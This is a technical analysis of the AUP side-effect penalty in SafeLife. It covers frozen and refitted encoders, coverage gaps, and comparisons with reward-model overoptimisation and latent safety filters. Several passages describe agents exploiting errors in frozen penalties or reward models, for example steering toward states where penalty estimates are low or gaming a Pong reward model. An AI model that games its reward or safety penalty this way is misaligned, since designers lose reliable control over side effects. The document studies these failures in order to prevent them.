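AUP_proj was weaker than AUP on most tasks. On prune-still-easy, it matched PPO on both reward and side effects, so its penalty had no measurable benefit there. On append-still, it was slightly worse than AUP on both measures. On append-still-easy, it earned less reward than AUP and had side effects similar to DQN, another standard learner trained without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested that the trained encoder may provide more structure than a random one.

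The published account of append-spawn first says that AUP_proj did extremely poorly, but a few sentences later says that it matched AUP on reward and cut PPO's side effects by 48%. The second statement is probably correct, because the discussion of the results also says that AUP_proj worked well on this task. For comparison, AUP cut side effects by 61%.

If so, an agent can sometimes get much of AUP's benefit without any learned features. But not every auxiliary reward works. When the researchers used the task reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent caused about as many side effects as PPO, because changes in its ability to earn the task reward did not correlate with the damage it caused.

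An auxiliary reward that sums pixels with random positive weights is a rough count of bright cells. Suppose a cell is brighter than the background and covers k pixels in the shrunken screen. If the cell disappears and each of those pixels darkens by d, the reward falls by kd/2 on average. The size of the fall depends on the weights, but the reward always falls because they are all positive. If the cell moves instead, the reward is as likely to rise as to fall, and the average change is 0. Preserving the ability to raise this count might therefore discourage some kinds of destruction. This could help explain why AUP_proj worked on append-spawn, but the experiments did not test it.

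The comparison does not isolate the effect of training the encoder, because the two conditions also differed in penalty weight. In the published settings, λ is 0.001 for AUP_proj and 0.1 for AUP. Even equal weights would not have made the penalties equally strong, since a sum over many pixels has a different scale from a single latent feature. A weak result for AUP_proj could be due to poor features or a poorly chosen λ.

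The comparison also can't show how much harm encoder drift would do, because neither encoder changes during policy training. Measuring that would require two groups of agents with the same autoencoder and λ, one with the encoder frozen and the other with it still training.

### What the preparation costs

AUP uses the first 1.1 million of its 5 million steps, or 22%, for preparation before the policy starts to learn. On append-still-easy, PPO converged in about 2 million steps. AUP matched PPO's reward at step 2.5 million, only 1.4 million steps after its policy began training, and was ahead by step 2.8 million.

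Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty was acting as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that guides an agent towards good behaviour on the task. This would be surprising, because designers usually need to know the task to build a shaping reward, and the encoder learned its feature without any information about it.

A run took 8 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) with AUP, a third more than the 6 it took with PPO. AUP_proj took 7.5, so the autoencoder accounts for roughly 0.5 GPU-hours of the difference and the rest of AUP for about 1.5.

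Each auxiliary reward needs its own Q-network and its own million steps of training, so using thirty, the default in the gridworlds, would take 30 million steps, six times the length of a whole SafeLife run. In practice one auxiliary reward was enough. The researchers suspected this was because destroying a pattern interferes with many goals at once. Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did poorly, and the researchers had no explanation.

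Outside a simulator, the preparation could itself cause damage. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in more realistic environments. Unlike a factory, a SafeLife level can be restarted after the agent wrecks it. The second stage lasts ten times as long and has the same problem, because the agent pursues the auxiliary goal for a million steps with no penalty for side effects. In the third stage λ starts near zero, so the penalty does little to discourage damage at first. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AUP only limits the side effects of the policy it eventually learns, and that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

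The reviewers also asked how more or less exploration would affect the auxiliary reward. The published experiments varied the number of levels but always collected 100,000 random steps in total, so they don't show whether fewer steps would be enough.

### Later work

No later AUP system with learned features appears to have reported results. In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the GitHub user udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The code keeps the staged structure, with one command that trains and saves an auxiliary Q-function and another that uses it to train a PPO agent with the AUP penalty. The documentation explains how to run both commands, using the game CoinRun as an example, but gives no scores for reward or side effects.

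Other work has used AUP without an encoder. In a later chapter of the thesis, Turner returned to small grids and used 20 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines AUP with auxiliary rewards that the designer supplies, which leaves open where those rewards come from in a large environment.

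## What a frozen encoder misses when the agent reaches new states

Staged training freezes the penalty before the task policy is trained, so the penalty is based on data from agents that behave differently from that policy. In SafeLife, the encoder learned from random actions and the auxiliary Q-network from an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal. The task policy then learned to build and clear patterns, which could lead it to boards that were rare in both datasets.

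A SafeLife agent has nine actions: four moves, four that create or destroy an adjacent cell, and the no-op. An agent choosing among them at random performs any particular sequence of ten actions about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Many sequences build the same pattern, so building something useful is likelier than that, but the odds fall quickly as the pattern grows. In the append tasks, the exit opens only once there are enough grey cells, so random play should yield few images of nearly finished levels.

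Random play produces damage, since four of the nine actions can alter a cell. But the damage is scattered, and few images will show a large new structure beside the green pattern the agent disturbed while building it. In larger worlds, a randomly acting agent also seldom gets far from its starting point, a problem Burda and colleagues raised.

### Two coverage gaps

*Coverage* is how well the training data represent the states the agent later visits. It can fail for the encoder or for the auxiliary Q-network. An *encoder gap* is a state unlike anything in the encoder's training images. A *Q-value gap* is a state, or an action in a state, on which the Q-network had little or no training. Either gap can occur without the other because the two networks learn from different data.

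The Q-network's data depend on the actions the auxiliary policy takes. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied. In their published settings, Turner and colleagues weighted this bonus at 0.01 for the auxiliary policy and 0.1 for the task policy. If destroying green cells does not raise the encoder's output, training does little to reinforce it in the auxiliary policy, and the Q-network gets few examples of an action whose effect it must later estimate. The penalty could then be wrong even if the encoder represented the damaged board perfectly.

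The SafeLife agent stops using its encoder once the Q-network is frozen, so an encoder gap can do harm only while the Q-network is learning. Any unfamiliar state that the task policy reaches is a Q-value gap. If a Q-network instead reads latent features, both gaps affect the penalty as soon as the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. If the Q-network keeps learning alongside the policy, the Q-value gap narrows with experience, but the encoder gap remains.

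An auxiliary goal is arbitrary, so whatever number the encoder assigns to an unfamiliar board becomes part of the goal. That number can't be wrong in the way that a network's prediction of human preferences can be. The random encoder in AUP_proj had no training images, yet it apparently worked well on append-spawn. An encoder gap is harmful when it makes the auxiliary goal insensitive to damage, or so irregular that the Q-network cannot learn it.

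### Missed damage and false penalties

In the earlier invented example, an intact object had a feature of +0.2, a broken one had −0.2, and the penalty for breaking it was 3.6. Suppose the agent enters a room with a kind of object that the encoder was not trained on, and the feature is +0.2 whether that object is intact or broken. Waiting and breaking the object are both worth 2, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.

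Two states can share a feature value without causing this problem. AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife with one latent feature, even though a single number cannot distinguish every board. The Q-values also depend on what the agent can reach later. If the agent can still raise the feature from one board but not from another, the Q-values differ even when the encoder gives both boards the same value. The penalty vanishes only when the encoder also gives matching values to the futures the agent can reach from each board.

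The opposite failure occurs when the encoder gives similar boards unrelated features. The Q-network then has no pattern to learn, so its errors grow. Larger errors lead to larger false penalties on harmless actions, which strengthen the bias towards inaction. That bias encourages the agent to stand still in an unfamiliar place rather than return to a familiar one.

These errors matter more because training favours actions with low estimated penalties. Suppose an agent can finish a task by any of ten routes, equally rewarding and equally damaging, each with a correct penalty of 4. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 2.5. With a hundred routes, it averages about 1.5. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, as it might be in familiar states, the lowest of ten would average about 3.7. The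 policy therefore tends to choose routes through states where the estimates are poor.

### The sweep over levels and latent features

The closest thing to a test of coverage in SafeLife is a set of runs on append-still-easy. Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels (8, 16, 32 or unlimited, with a new level every episode in the unlimited setting) and the number of latent features (1, 4, 16 or 64). Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels.

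The total amount of training did not change, so more levels meant less data on each. The researchers divided the encoder's 100,000 screens equally among the levels. The other figures below are approximate, because the agents encountered the levels in random order.

| Training levels | Encoder screens per level | Q-network steps per level | Policy steps per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12,500 | 125,000 | 487,500 |
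| 16 | 6,250 | 62,500 | 243,750 |
| 32 | 3,125 | 31,250 | 121,875 |
| Unlimited | Up to 1,001 | Up to 1,001 | Up to 1,001 |

The last row is calculated as if all three stages used a new level for each episode, which could last at most 1,001 steps. On that assumption, the encoder's images could have come from as few as 100 levels, while the policy trained on at least 3,896. Almost every level the policy trained on would have been new to the encoder.

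Turner and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that a single latent feature has too little capacity to encode many levels. They were explaining why reward fell as levels were added when the encoder had one feature, but the same limit could weaken the penalty. In their original submission, they had attributed the drop in reward to PPO generalizing poorly. A NeurIPS reviewer was not convinced, because PPO without a penalty did not get significantly worse as levels were added.

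If capacity were the main problem, extra features should have helped most when there were many levels. With unlimited levels, at least one setting with several features showed signs of reducing side effects without reducing reward. But in most settings, extra features made side effects worse.

Extra features also change the strength of the penalty. If the features are independent and have the same spread, a sum of 64 of them with random weights between 0 and 1 varies about 4.6 times as much as a single feature. The main comparison kept λ the same, so agents with more features may have trained under a stronger penalty as well as a richer goal.

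The design cannot separate the effects of thin coverage from those of limited capacity, and each setting's result is an average of only three trials. A cleaner test would keep 12,500 screens per level (400,000 for 32 levels) and increase the Q-network's training in the same proportion. If side effects still rose, too little data for the penalty would be a less likely cause.

Even so, AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO for every number of levels tested. A frozen penalty therefore kept some of its benefit on levels its encoder had probably never seen.

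### Ten million more steps

A reviewer asked whether longer training might make an agent overfit the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. In response, Turner and colleagues extended training from 5 million to 15 million steps with three random seeds, which increased the policy's own training from 3.9 million to 13.9 million steps.

| Task | Change in side effects between 5 and 15 million steps |
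|---|---|
| append-still | −53% |
| append-still-easy | −24% |
| prune-still-easy | −12% |
| append-spawn | +17% |

On the three tasks where the board changes only when the agent acts, side effects fell even though the policy had more than three times as long to exploit weaknesses in the penalty. This is good evidence against rapid exploitation on familiar levels, but weaker evidence about new states, because the agents kept training on the same eight levels that the encoder's images came from.

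One would expect a coverage problem in append-spawn, since its spawners keep producing new arrangements of cells. The 17% increase in side effects is consistent with this, but with three seeds and no reported spread, it could also be chance. The researchers also didn't compare the frozen penalty with an updated one, so the increase can't be attributed to freezing. The increase was modest. In the version of the paper then under review, AUP caused 46% as many side effects as PPO on this task, and a 17% increase would bring that to about 54% of PPO's level at 5 million steps.

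### Frozen reward models

There is more evidence about *reward models*, networks that learn to predict human judgments and then supply the reward for training a policy. Training pushes a policy to raise this reward and an AUP agent to lower its penalty, and in both cases it can exploit a frozen network's errors.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give an early example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games using comparisons between pairs of short video clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that fell in proportion to the time elapsed, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning. For these tests, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

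The agents whose reward models were trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the states the agent visited changed as it learned. The problem lay in the early data, and the experiment doesn't show whether a frozen reward model would have worked if those data had included skilled play.

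The same thing happens with language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward model's scores keep rising as the language model's responses move away from those in the comparisons the reward model was trained on, while the responses stop improving or get worse.

They also explain why more data of the original kind may not help. Training finds the reward model that best fits the original responses. If the network can't represent human preferences exactly, it can only approximate them, and even with unlimited data, the best approximation for the original responses is generally not the best one for later responses.

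A one-feature encoder has to discard far more information, and the feature it learns suits the screens from random play. Doubling the number of those screens would make the estimate of that feature more accurate, but it would not make the feature suit a skilled agent. Changing the mix of screens could do so. Coverage and capacity are therefore linked, which is another reason the SafeLife sweep is hard to interpret.

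To estimate how much freezing the reward model hurt performance, Ackermann and colleagues retrained it twice on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current language model was likely to produce. In a summarization task, the share of summaries that scored higher than a reference summary under a larger reward model rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

But the method also let the language model move further from its starting point. In a separate test with one random seed and the original reward model, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain didn't require a better reward model.

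### Latent safety filters

Work on robot safety comes closer to AUP because its methods also learn values on top of a trained encoder. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced *latent safety filters* in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A filter uses a pretrained *world model*, made up of an encoder and a network that predicts how the latent features will change after each action. The filter learns from these predictions how close the robot will come to a failure even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. When the robot's policy proposes an action that would make failure unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safer one.

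Unlike AUP, the filter learns from examples that people have labelled as failures, but it still depends on the world model's data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the prediction showed the car jumping to a familiar, safe position outside it. A filter relying on that prediction would not intervene.

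Seo and colleagues added a measure of how unfamiliar each predicted step was and trained the filter to treat very unfamiliar steps as failures. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts, and each test covered 1,000 starting positions.

| | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
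|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Filter that also avoids unfamiliar steps | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

The original filter prevented about a quarter of the failures, and avoiding unfamiliar steps prevented about half. Avoiding unfamiliar steps also led to five times as many interventions and more unfinished attempts, but the share of successful attempts still rose from 68% to 72%. An AUP agent that avoided unfamiliar states would probably face a similar trade-off, since some of those states are harmless or necessary for the task.

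### Detecting unfamiliar states

Checking whether a state's latent features are unusual can fail to detect an unfamiliar situation, because the encoder may give it ordinary features, as in the car example. In another test with the car, the training data never entered the unsafe region. A filter that measured familiarity from the features alone recognized 56% of unsafe states. Using the features and the action together increased this to 87%, and the researchers' own measure increased it to 95%.

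Their measure uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random parameters and learn from the same data. Each network predicts a range of possible next features. The measure is

u = (entropy of the combined prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions)

where entropy describes how spread out a prediction is. If the outcome is random but well understood, every network predicts the same wide range, the two terms are equal and u is 0. If the networks have too little data, they make different predictions, which spreads out the combined prediction and raises u. This distinction would matter on append-spawn, where spawners make the next board unpredictable even in familiar situations.

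The measure also needs a threshold, which Seo and colleagues set using held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. They scored each trajectory by a high percentile of its u values, so that a few noisy steps would not dominate, and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With 99 trajectories and a 5% tolerance, for example, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below that threshold.

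This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch unfamiliar states, because the calibration data contain none. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognized from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues also warn that a world model can be inaccurate in states that count as familiar.

A designer could adapt the idea to AUP by training several Q-networks on the same auxiliary reward and measuring how much they disagree about Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅). Comparing these differences is better than comparing the Q-values because errors that affect both actions equally cancel out. With the SafeLife procedure, in which each network gathers its own experience, five networks would need 5 million steps.

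Disagreement between Q-networks can reveal a Q-value gap but miss an encoder gap. If the encoder assigns the same feature to intact and broken objects, all five networks learn from a reward that is the same for both, and they may all predict that breaking the object changes nothing. A designer could look for encoder gaps by keeping the decoder and measuring its error in rebuilding new screens. But a decoder working from one number rebuilds every screen poorly, and a small broken object may change too few pixels to raise the error noticeably.

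*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends that engineers track the distribution of reward-model scores, look for high scores with little independent support, and test the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. In AUP, the equivalent of a poorly supported high score is an unusually low penalty on an action that visibly changes the environment. A falling average penalty is not informative by itself, because the average drops both when the agent becomes more careful and when it finds ways to do damage that the penalty misses.

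### Widening coverage before freezing

For append-spawn, the researchers prepared the encoder and the Q-network on every kind of board the agent would face, but this does not supply the states that only a skilled agent reaches. One could get these states by training a temporary policy on the task reward alone, saving screens from every stage of its training, and adding them to the random ones before training the encoder. In SafeLife, this would add as much as 6 GPU-hours to an 8-GPU-hour run. Outside a simulator, the temporary policy would also cause the damage that AUP is supposed to prevent.

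Starting some of the Q-network's training episodes from the saved states could improve its coverage too. Those episodes would need to include destructive actions, since the Q-network has to learn what the agent can no longer achieve afterwards. In the block task, a filter whose world model learned only from successful attempts had a failure rate of 28%, compared with 20% for the filter trained on both safe and unsafe attempts. For a later test on a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues combined 480 successful attempts with 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower.

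Reweighting old data, as Ackermann and colleagues did, takes fewer resources but suits language models better than SafeLife, because a language model's early responses already somewhat resemble its later ones. In SafeLife, if a skilled policy reliably performs a particular ten-action sequence, one random example of it would need a weight of about 3.5 billion, and 100,000 random steps would almost certainly contain no such example.

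None of these methods covers states that nobody anticipated. For those, the designer has to collect data from the policy as it learns and update the networks behind the penalty. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how, when reward models are updated this way, the current policy generates the training data for its own evaluator.

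## Refitting the encoder at intervals

Periodic refitting retrains the encoder on states that the policy has reached, then holds it fixed until the next refit. Between refits, the auxiliary Q-values have a fixed target, as in staged training. A refit can fill gaps in the encoder's training data, but it also changes the auxiliary goal, so the agent has to learn new Q-values. No researchers appear to have published results for an AUP agent with a refitted encoder. SafeLife's figures allow an estimate of the extra training required, but the evidence on the benefits of refitting comes from other kinds of agents.

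### The refitting cycle

A designer who refits the encoder during policy training goes through five steps:

1. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
2. Mix these with states saved earlier, including those from random play.
3. Retrain the encoder on the mixture and freeze it.
4. Retrain the auxiliary Q-network on the new auxiliary reward, w·E(s), and freeze it.
5. Switch the penalty from the old Q-network to the new one.

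The old Q-network supplies the penalty until the switch. Its coverage is out of date, but it still measures one consistent goal.

The refit needs new states to cover what the old encoder missed, and it needs old states because the encoder may otherwise stop representing damage. When the penalty works well, the agent seldom breaks anything, so few of its screens show broken patterns, and a feature that detects those patterns does little to help an autoencoder reconstruct the screens. Pooling all the screens doesn't solve this, because after 1.3 million steps of policy training, SafeLife's 100,000 random screens would make up only 7% of the pool. It would be safer to fix the proportions of old and new screens in each training batch.

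The worst shortcut is to update the encoder without updating the Q-values. If the Q-network takes raw observations as input, as in SafeLife, the refit has no effect on the penalty, although the designer may believe that coverage has improved. If the Q-network takes latent features as input, the penalty changes at once for no good reason. In the invented room, for example, the reversed feature moved the penalty from breaking the object to hitting the pieces. A frozen Q-network would keep that error until the next refit.

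Switching before the new Q-values have settled is also risky. In the same room, the penalty for breaking the object fell to 0.16 partway through relearning because of stale Q-values. Both Q-values in each difference must come from the same network. The Q-value of waiting was 2 before the reversal and 1.24 after it, so an agent that took Q(s,a) from the new network and Q(s,∅) from the old one would incur a penalty of 0.76 for doing nothing, when that penalty should always be 0.

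After the switch, the policy has to adapt to a different penalty. Turner and colleagues raised λ slowly, partly because an agent that faces a high penalty too early avoids it by doing nothing. A refit late in training introduces a new goal when λ is already high. Lowering λ would give the policy time to adapt but would weaken the protection. Gradually blending the old penalty into the new one avoids this problem, but requires running two Q-networks during the transition.

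The designer could also restart the policy from scratch. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines this choice for language models, where engineers repeatedly retrain a reward model on new human feedback and then train the language model against it. The language models tended to exploit the reward model's errors less over successive rounds, although the gains in performance shrank. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far training could go, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation. An AUP policy that has learned to do damage the old penalty missed might likewise keep doing it after a refit.

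### What refitting would cost in SafeLife

One pass through SafeLife's preparation takes 1.1 million steps. The table shows what happens if the designer repeats it within the usual 5 million steps.

| Further passes | Preparation | Share of 5 million steps | Left for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 22% | 3.9 million |
| 1 | 2.2 million | 44% | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 3.3 million | 66% | 1.7 million |
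| 3 | 4.4 million | 88% | 0.6 million |

On append-still-easy, the AUP agent needed 1.4 million steps of policy training to match PPO's reward. If the run's length stayed fixed, two further passes would leave barely enough steps for that, and three would leave less than half the number needed. If the designer kept the policy's 3.9 million steps and lengthened the run instead, three further passes would bring the total to 8.3 million steps. At PPO's speed, and allowing half a GPU-hour for each autoencoder, those three passes would add about 5 GPU-hours to a run that now takes 8.

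Later passes don't need a separate collection stage, because the policy produces screens as it trains. But collection takes only 100,000 steps. Dropping it from three further passes reduces preparation from 88% to 82% of the budget, so any large saving has to come from the Q-network.

A *warm start* begins each retraining from the old network's parameters instead of random ones. If a warm-started Q-network needed 250,000 steps instead of 1 million, and the policy supplied the screens, three refits would bring preparation to 1.85 million steps, or 37%. The 250,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many steps an AUP agent would need. The number depends on how far the goal has moved. After the reversal in the invented room, the correct value of having broken the object goes from −2 to 2. A warm start then begins with an error of 4, while an estimate of 0 begins with an error of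 2, so the old Q-values are a worse starting point than zero. Warm-starting the encoder as well therefore makes sense, because small updates are less likely to reverse a feature than retraining from random parameters.

Off-policy learning could save more environment steps. After a refit, the agent could use the new encoder to compute w·E(s) for each state in its stored experience, then learn the new Q-values from the results. In principle this needs no further environment steps, so preparation would stay at 22% however often the designer refitted the encoder. But the stored experience would need to include destructive actions, and a careful policy takes few of them.

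It would also take computing time. In SafeLife, the off-policy learner DQN took 16 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. DQN learned append-still-easy more slowly than AUP but eventually earned more reward, and it did extremely poorly on append-spawn. Those runs trained DQN on the task reward, so they don't show how well it would learn an auxiliary goal.

Turner and colleagues suggested learning the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅) directly, instead of the two Q-values, as another way to reduce computation. Some refits might then require little relearning. For example, if a refit only added a constant to the auxiliary reward in a task that never ends, an agent that had learned the differences would have nothing to relearn.

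### Frequent updates to a policy's input

The most direct evidence on how often to update an encoder concerns encoders that supply a policy's input. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied six simulated control tasks, such as walking and catching a ball in a cup. Agents that learned from images did much worse than agents given the exact positions and speeds of the simulated body. In the walking task, they scored 33 on average, compared with 974 for the agents given exact positions and speeds.

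To narrow this gap, Yarats and colleagues trained a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra factor β on the loss term that keeps the features near a fixed distribution. They first trained it on images from a random policy. An agent then learned from the latent features for N steps while the encoder stayed fixed. They then updated the encoder on the agent's newer images and repeated the cycle. They varied N from infinity (no updates after pretraining) down to 1 (an update at every step). The agent performed better the more often they updated the encoder, but even at N = 1 it fell short of the agent that had exact information.

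Yarats and colleagues then tried to make the features more useful for the task. Their agent was a soft actor-critic, in which one network (the *actor*) chooses actions and another (the *critic*) estimates their Q-values. Until then, only the autoencoder's objective had trained the encoder. They now also trained it with *gradients* from the actor and the critic, which indicate how to change a network's parameters. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than the one whose encoder learned from images alone.

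In the experiments, two things hurt the agent's performance. The first was noise from the β-VAE, which draws its codes at random, so smaller values of β gave better results. The second was the actor's gradients. The actor and critic shared the encoder, so an update that made the actor's choices score higher also changed the Q-values used to score them. Blocking the actor's gradients to the encoder while keeping the critic's improved performance considerably. The final version also replaced the β-VAE with a deterministic autoencoder, and it matched the best model-based methods of the time.

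These results do not show that frequent updates are good for an encoder that defines a reward. In those experiments, the encoder was an input to the policy, and the task reward stayed the same throughout. An update changed the numbers that described an image but not the correct Q-value of each action in that situation, so the networks could keep learning towards the same target with better information. In AUP, an update to the encoder changes the target. Updating at every step, which worked best for Yarats and colleagues, would leave the auxiliary Q-values with no fixed target.

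An agent can use one encoder for its input and another to define its goals. The input encoder could then learn as often as helps the policy, while the goal encoder stayed frozen or changed rarely. In SafeLife, the policy already took the game's internal state as input and did not use the encoder that defined the auxiliary goal.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) limits how much each encoder update can disrupt the policy that takes the encoder's output as input. The method trains a "teacher" agent whose policy a "student" with more limited observations can take over. Each round, it collects experience, updates the encoders several times with the policy fixed, then freezes the encoders and updates the policy. During the encoder phase, a stability term penalizes any difference between the policy's outputs under the changing encoder and its outputs under a frozen copy from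 the start of the phase. This lets the features change as long as the policy's outputs stay nearly the same.

Removing the stability term lowered the teacher's performance on two tasks and made little or no difference on the other two. In TunnelVision, a grid where the student sees only the obstacles in front of it, the teacher's success rate fell from 100% to 55%. On a simulated running task, its score fell from 2,628 to 2,353. Mammadov and colleagues also blocked the policy's gradients from the encoder, because the encoder otherwise picked up information that only the teacher had.

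RAIL's encoder doesn't define a reward either. An AUP version could keep penalties on familiar observations close to those from a frozen copy. This would make the switch less abrupt but also carry over any mistakes in the old penalties.

### Refitting the predictions instead of the encoder

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) proposed repeated refitting for agents that learn a model of their environment. Their agent has a world model, whose encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, and a small controller that chooses actions. In their proposal, the agent acts in the real environment, saves its observations, improves its predictive model, trains the controller inside the model's predictions, and repeats these steps until it can do the task. Ha and Schmidhuber argued that hard environments require this because an agent can reach some parts of them only after it has learned to act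 well.

The experiments in *World Models* needed only one round of training. In a car-racing game, an autoencoder and a predictor trained on 10,000 random episodes supported a controller that averaged 906 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The paper therefore provides less direct support for refitting at intervals than its frequent citation might suggest. Its autoencoder also defines no goals. When the controller trains inside the model, the model predicts the reward, but that prediction estimates a real reward that exists independently. An AUP auxiliary reward has no independent original against which a designer could check a new encoder.

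*Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) describes an agent that used the repeated procedure on car racing. In each round, the agent collected 500 new episodes and stored them with the old ones. Images from 10,000 random episodes were enough to train the autoencoder in all the experiments, but training the predictor only on random play limited how well the agent drove. Improving the predictor therefore mattered more than retraining the autoencoder.

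This suggests that an AUP designer could use less compute by keeping the encoder frozen and retraining only the auxiliary Q-network on states the policy has reached. Retraining could close a Q-value gap but not an encoder gap. The auxiliary goal would stay the same, so new penalties would remain comparable with old ones, and a warm start would be safe because the correct Q-values would not have changed.

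Another compromise is to keep training the encoder but update it less often than the model that uses its output. The agent in *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) updates its autoencoder only on every second training step after a warm-up period, so that the targets of its predictive network change more slowly.

### When a refitted encoder defines the goal

Some robot-learning methods do refit an encoder that defines the reward. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained robot arms to reach, push objects and open doors from camera images, without a task reward from the environment. Their method, RIG, draws a random point z from the latent space as a goal and rewards the agent for getting close to it:

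r = −‖E(s) − z‖

For most of the simulated tasks, Nair and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 10,000 images. They then retrained it every few episodes on a mixture of those images and images from the agent's exploration, because an improving policy can reach states that the encoder represents poorly.

RIG handles a changing reward by recomputing it. The agent stores observations and re-encodes each one with the current encoder whenever it learns from it. An AUP agent could recompute w·E(s) in the same way. But some of RIG's goals stay in memory as latent points from an older encoder, so after a refit the same numbers may describe a different arrangement of objects. AUP's weights w have the same problem because they stay fixed while the features they multiply change meaning.

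A change in a goal's meaning affects RIG less than AUP. RIG trains its Q-network on thousands of goals, with the goal as an input, and half of the training examples use a goal freshly drawn from the latent space. If a stored goal changes meaning, it still trains the network to reach something. AUP computes the penalty for every action from one or a few auxiliary goals, so a change in any of them affects all the penalties.

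The evidence that refitting helped RIG is also limited. Nair and colleagues ran a version that started with an untrained autoencoder and trained it every 3,000 steps on all the images collected so far. It learned good policies and did much better than a version whose autoencoder was never trained. This shows that a policy and the encoder that defines its goals can learn during the same run. For AUP, however, the relevant comparison is between a refitted encoder and one that is trained first and then frozen, which is a much stronger baseline than an untrained encoder.

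Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, improved the choice of data for each refit. With RIG alone, the agent kept setting goals near its starting position, so its images showed closed doors and objects that had barely moved, and refitting on them reinforced the pattern. Skew-Fit gives each stored state s a weight

q(s)^α

where q(s) is the autoencoder's estimate of how common the state is and α is between −1 and 0. At α = −1, a state that is 100 times rarer gets 100 times the weight. At α = −½ it gets 10 times the weight, and at α = 0 all states count equally.

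In one test, Pong and colleagues trained autoencoders on images in which the door was nearly always closed, then measured how well each one modelled an even mix of door positions. Weighting the training images removed about four-fifths of the gap in score between training on the uneven set and training on an even one. The gap was small, about 2.6 on a score of roughly 20,000, but on the simulated pushing task, weighting also halved the final distance between the object and its goal. Since the weights affected the choice of practice goals as well as the encoder's training, better features may account for only part of that gain.

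For AUP, this kind of weighting would help keep rare images of damage in the encoder's training data. It can't supply images that the agent never collected, and it depends on the autoencoder assigning a low probability to damaged states. Pong and colleagues left the weights out for the first 5,000 steps because the early estimates were too inaccurate. An AUP designer would want to borrow only the weighting, because Skew-Fit also sends the agent to rare states, and in AUP some of those are the accidents that the penalty is meant to prevent.

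Skew-Fit refits its encoder far more often than would be practical in SafeLife. It retrains the autoencoder every 500, 1,000 or 4,000 steps, depending on the schedule, and starts training the policy and Q-networks only after the first 10,000 steps, so that the features can become relatively stable. The robots learned despite the frequent changes, and one reached a 95% success rate at opening a real door. But they needed only a policy that reached its goals. A policy can do that with inaccurate Q-values as long as the best action has the highest value, whereas an AUP penalty depends on the size of the difference between two actions' Q-values.

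Another approach restricts how far each update can move the features. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) studies two-level agents, in which the upper level picks subgoals in a latent space and the encoder determines the lower level's reward for reaching them. The method penalizes feature changes more strongly for states that the encoder already represents well, so most of the change falls on states that it represents badly. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) considers a range of possible encoders instead of a single one, and also produced stable subgoals that helped keep the lower level's reward steady. In AUP, restricting feature changes for familiar states would protect their Q-values while letting the features of new states improve.

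### Fixed intervals or an alarm

A designer can refit the encoder on a schedule or only when a coverage alarm detects unfamiliar states. Engineers face the same choice with forecasting and fraud-detection systems. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that they commonly retrain at fixed intervals, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated rule does better. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), malware classifiers were on average much more accurate with periodic retraining than with none. Retraining only after an alarm gave about the same accuracy as retraining at every interval, which suggests that some scheduled updates were unnecessary.

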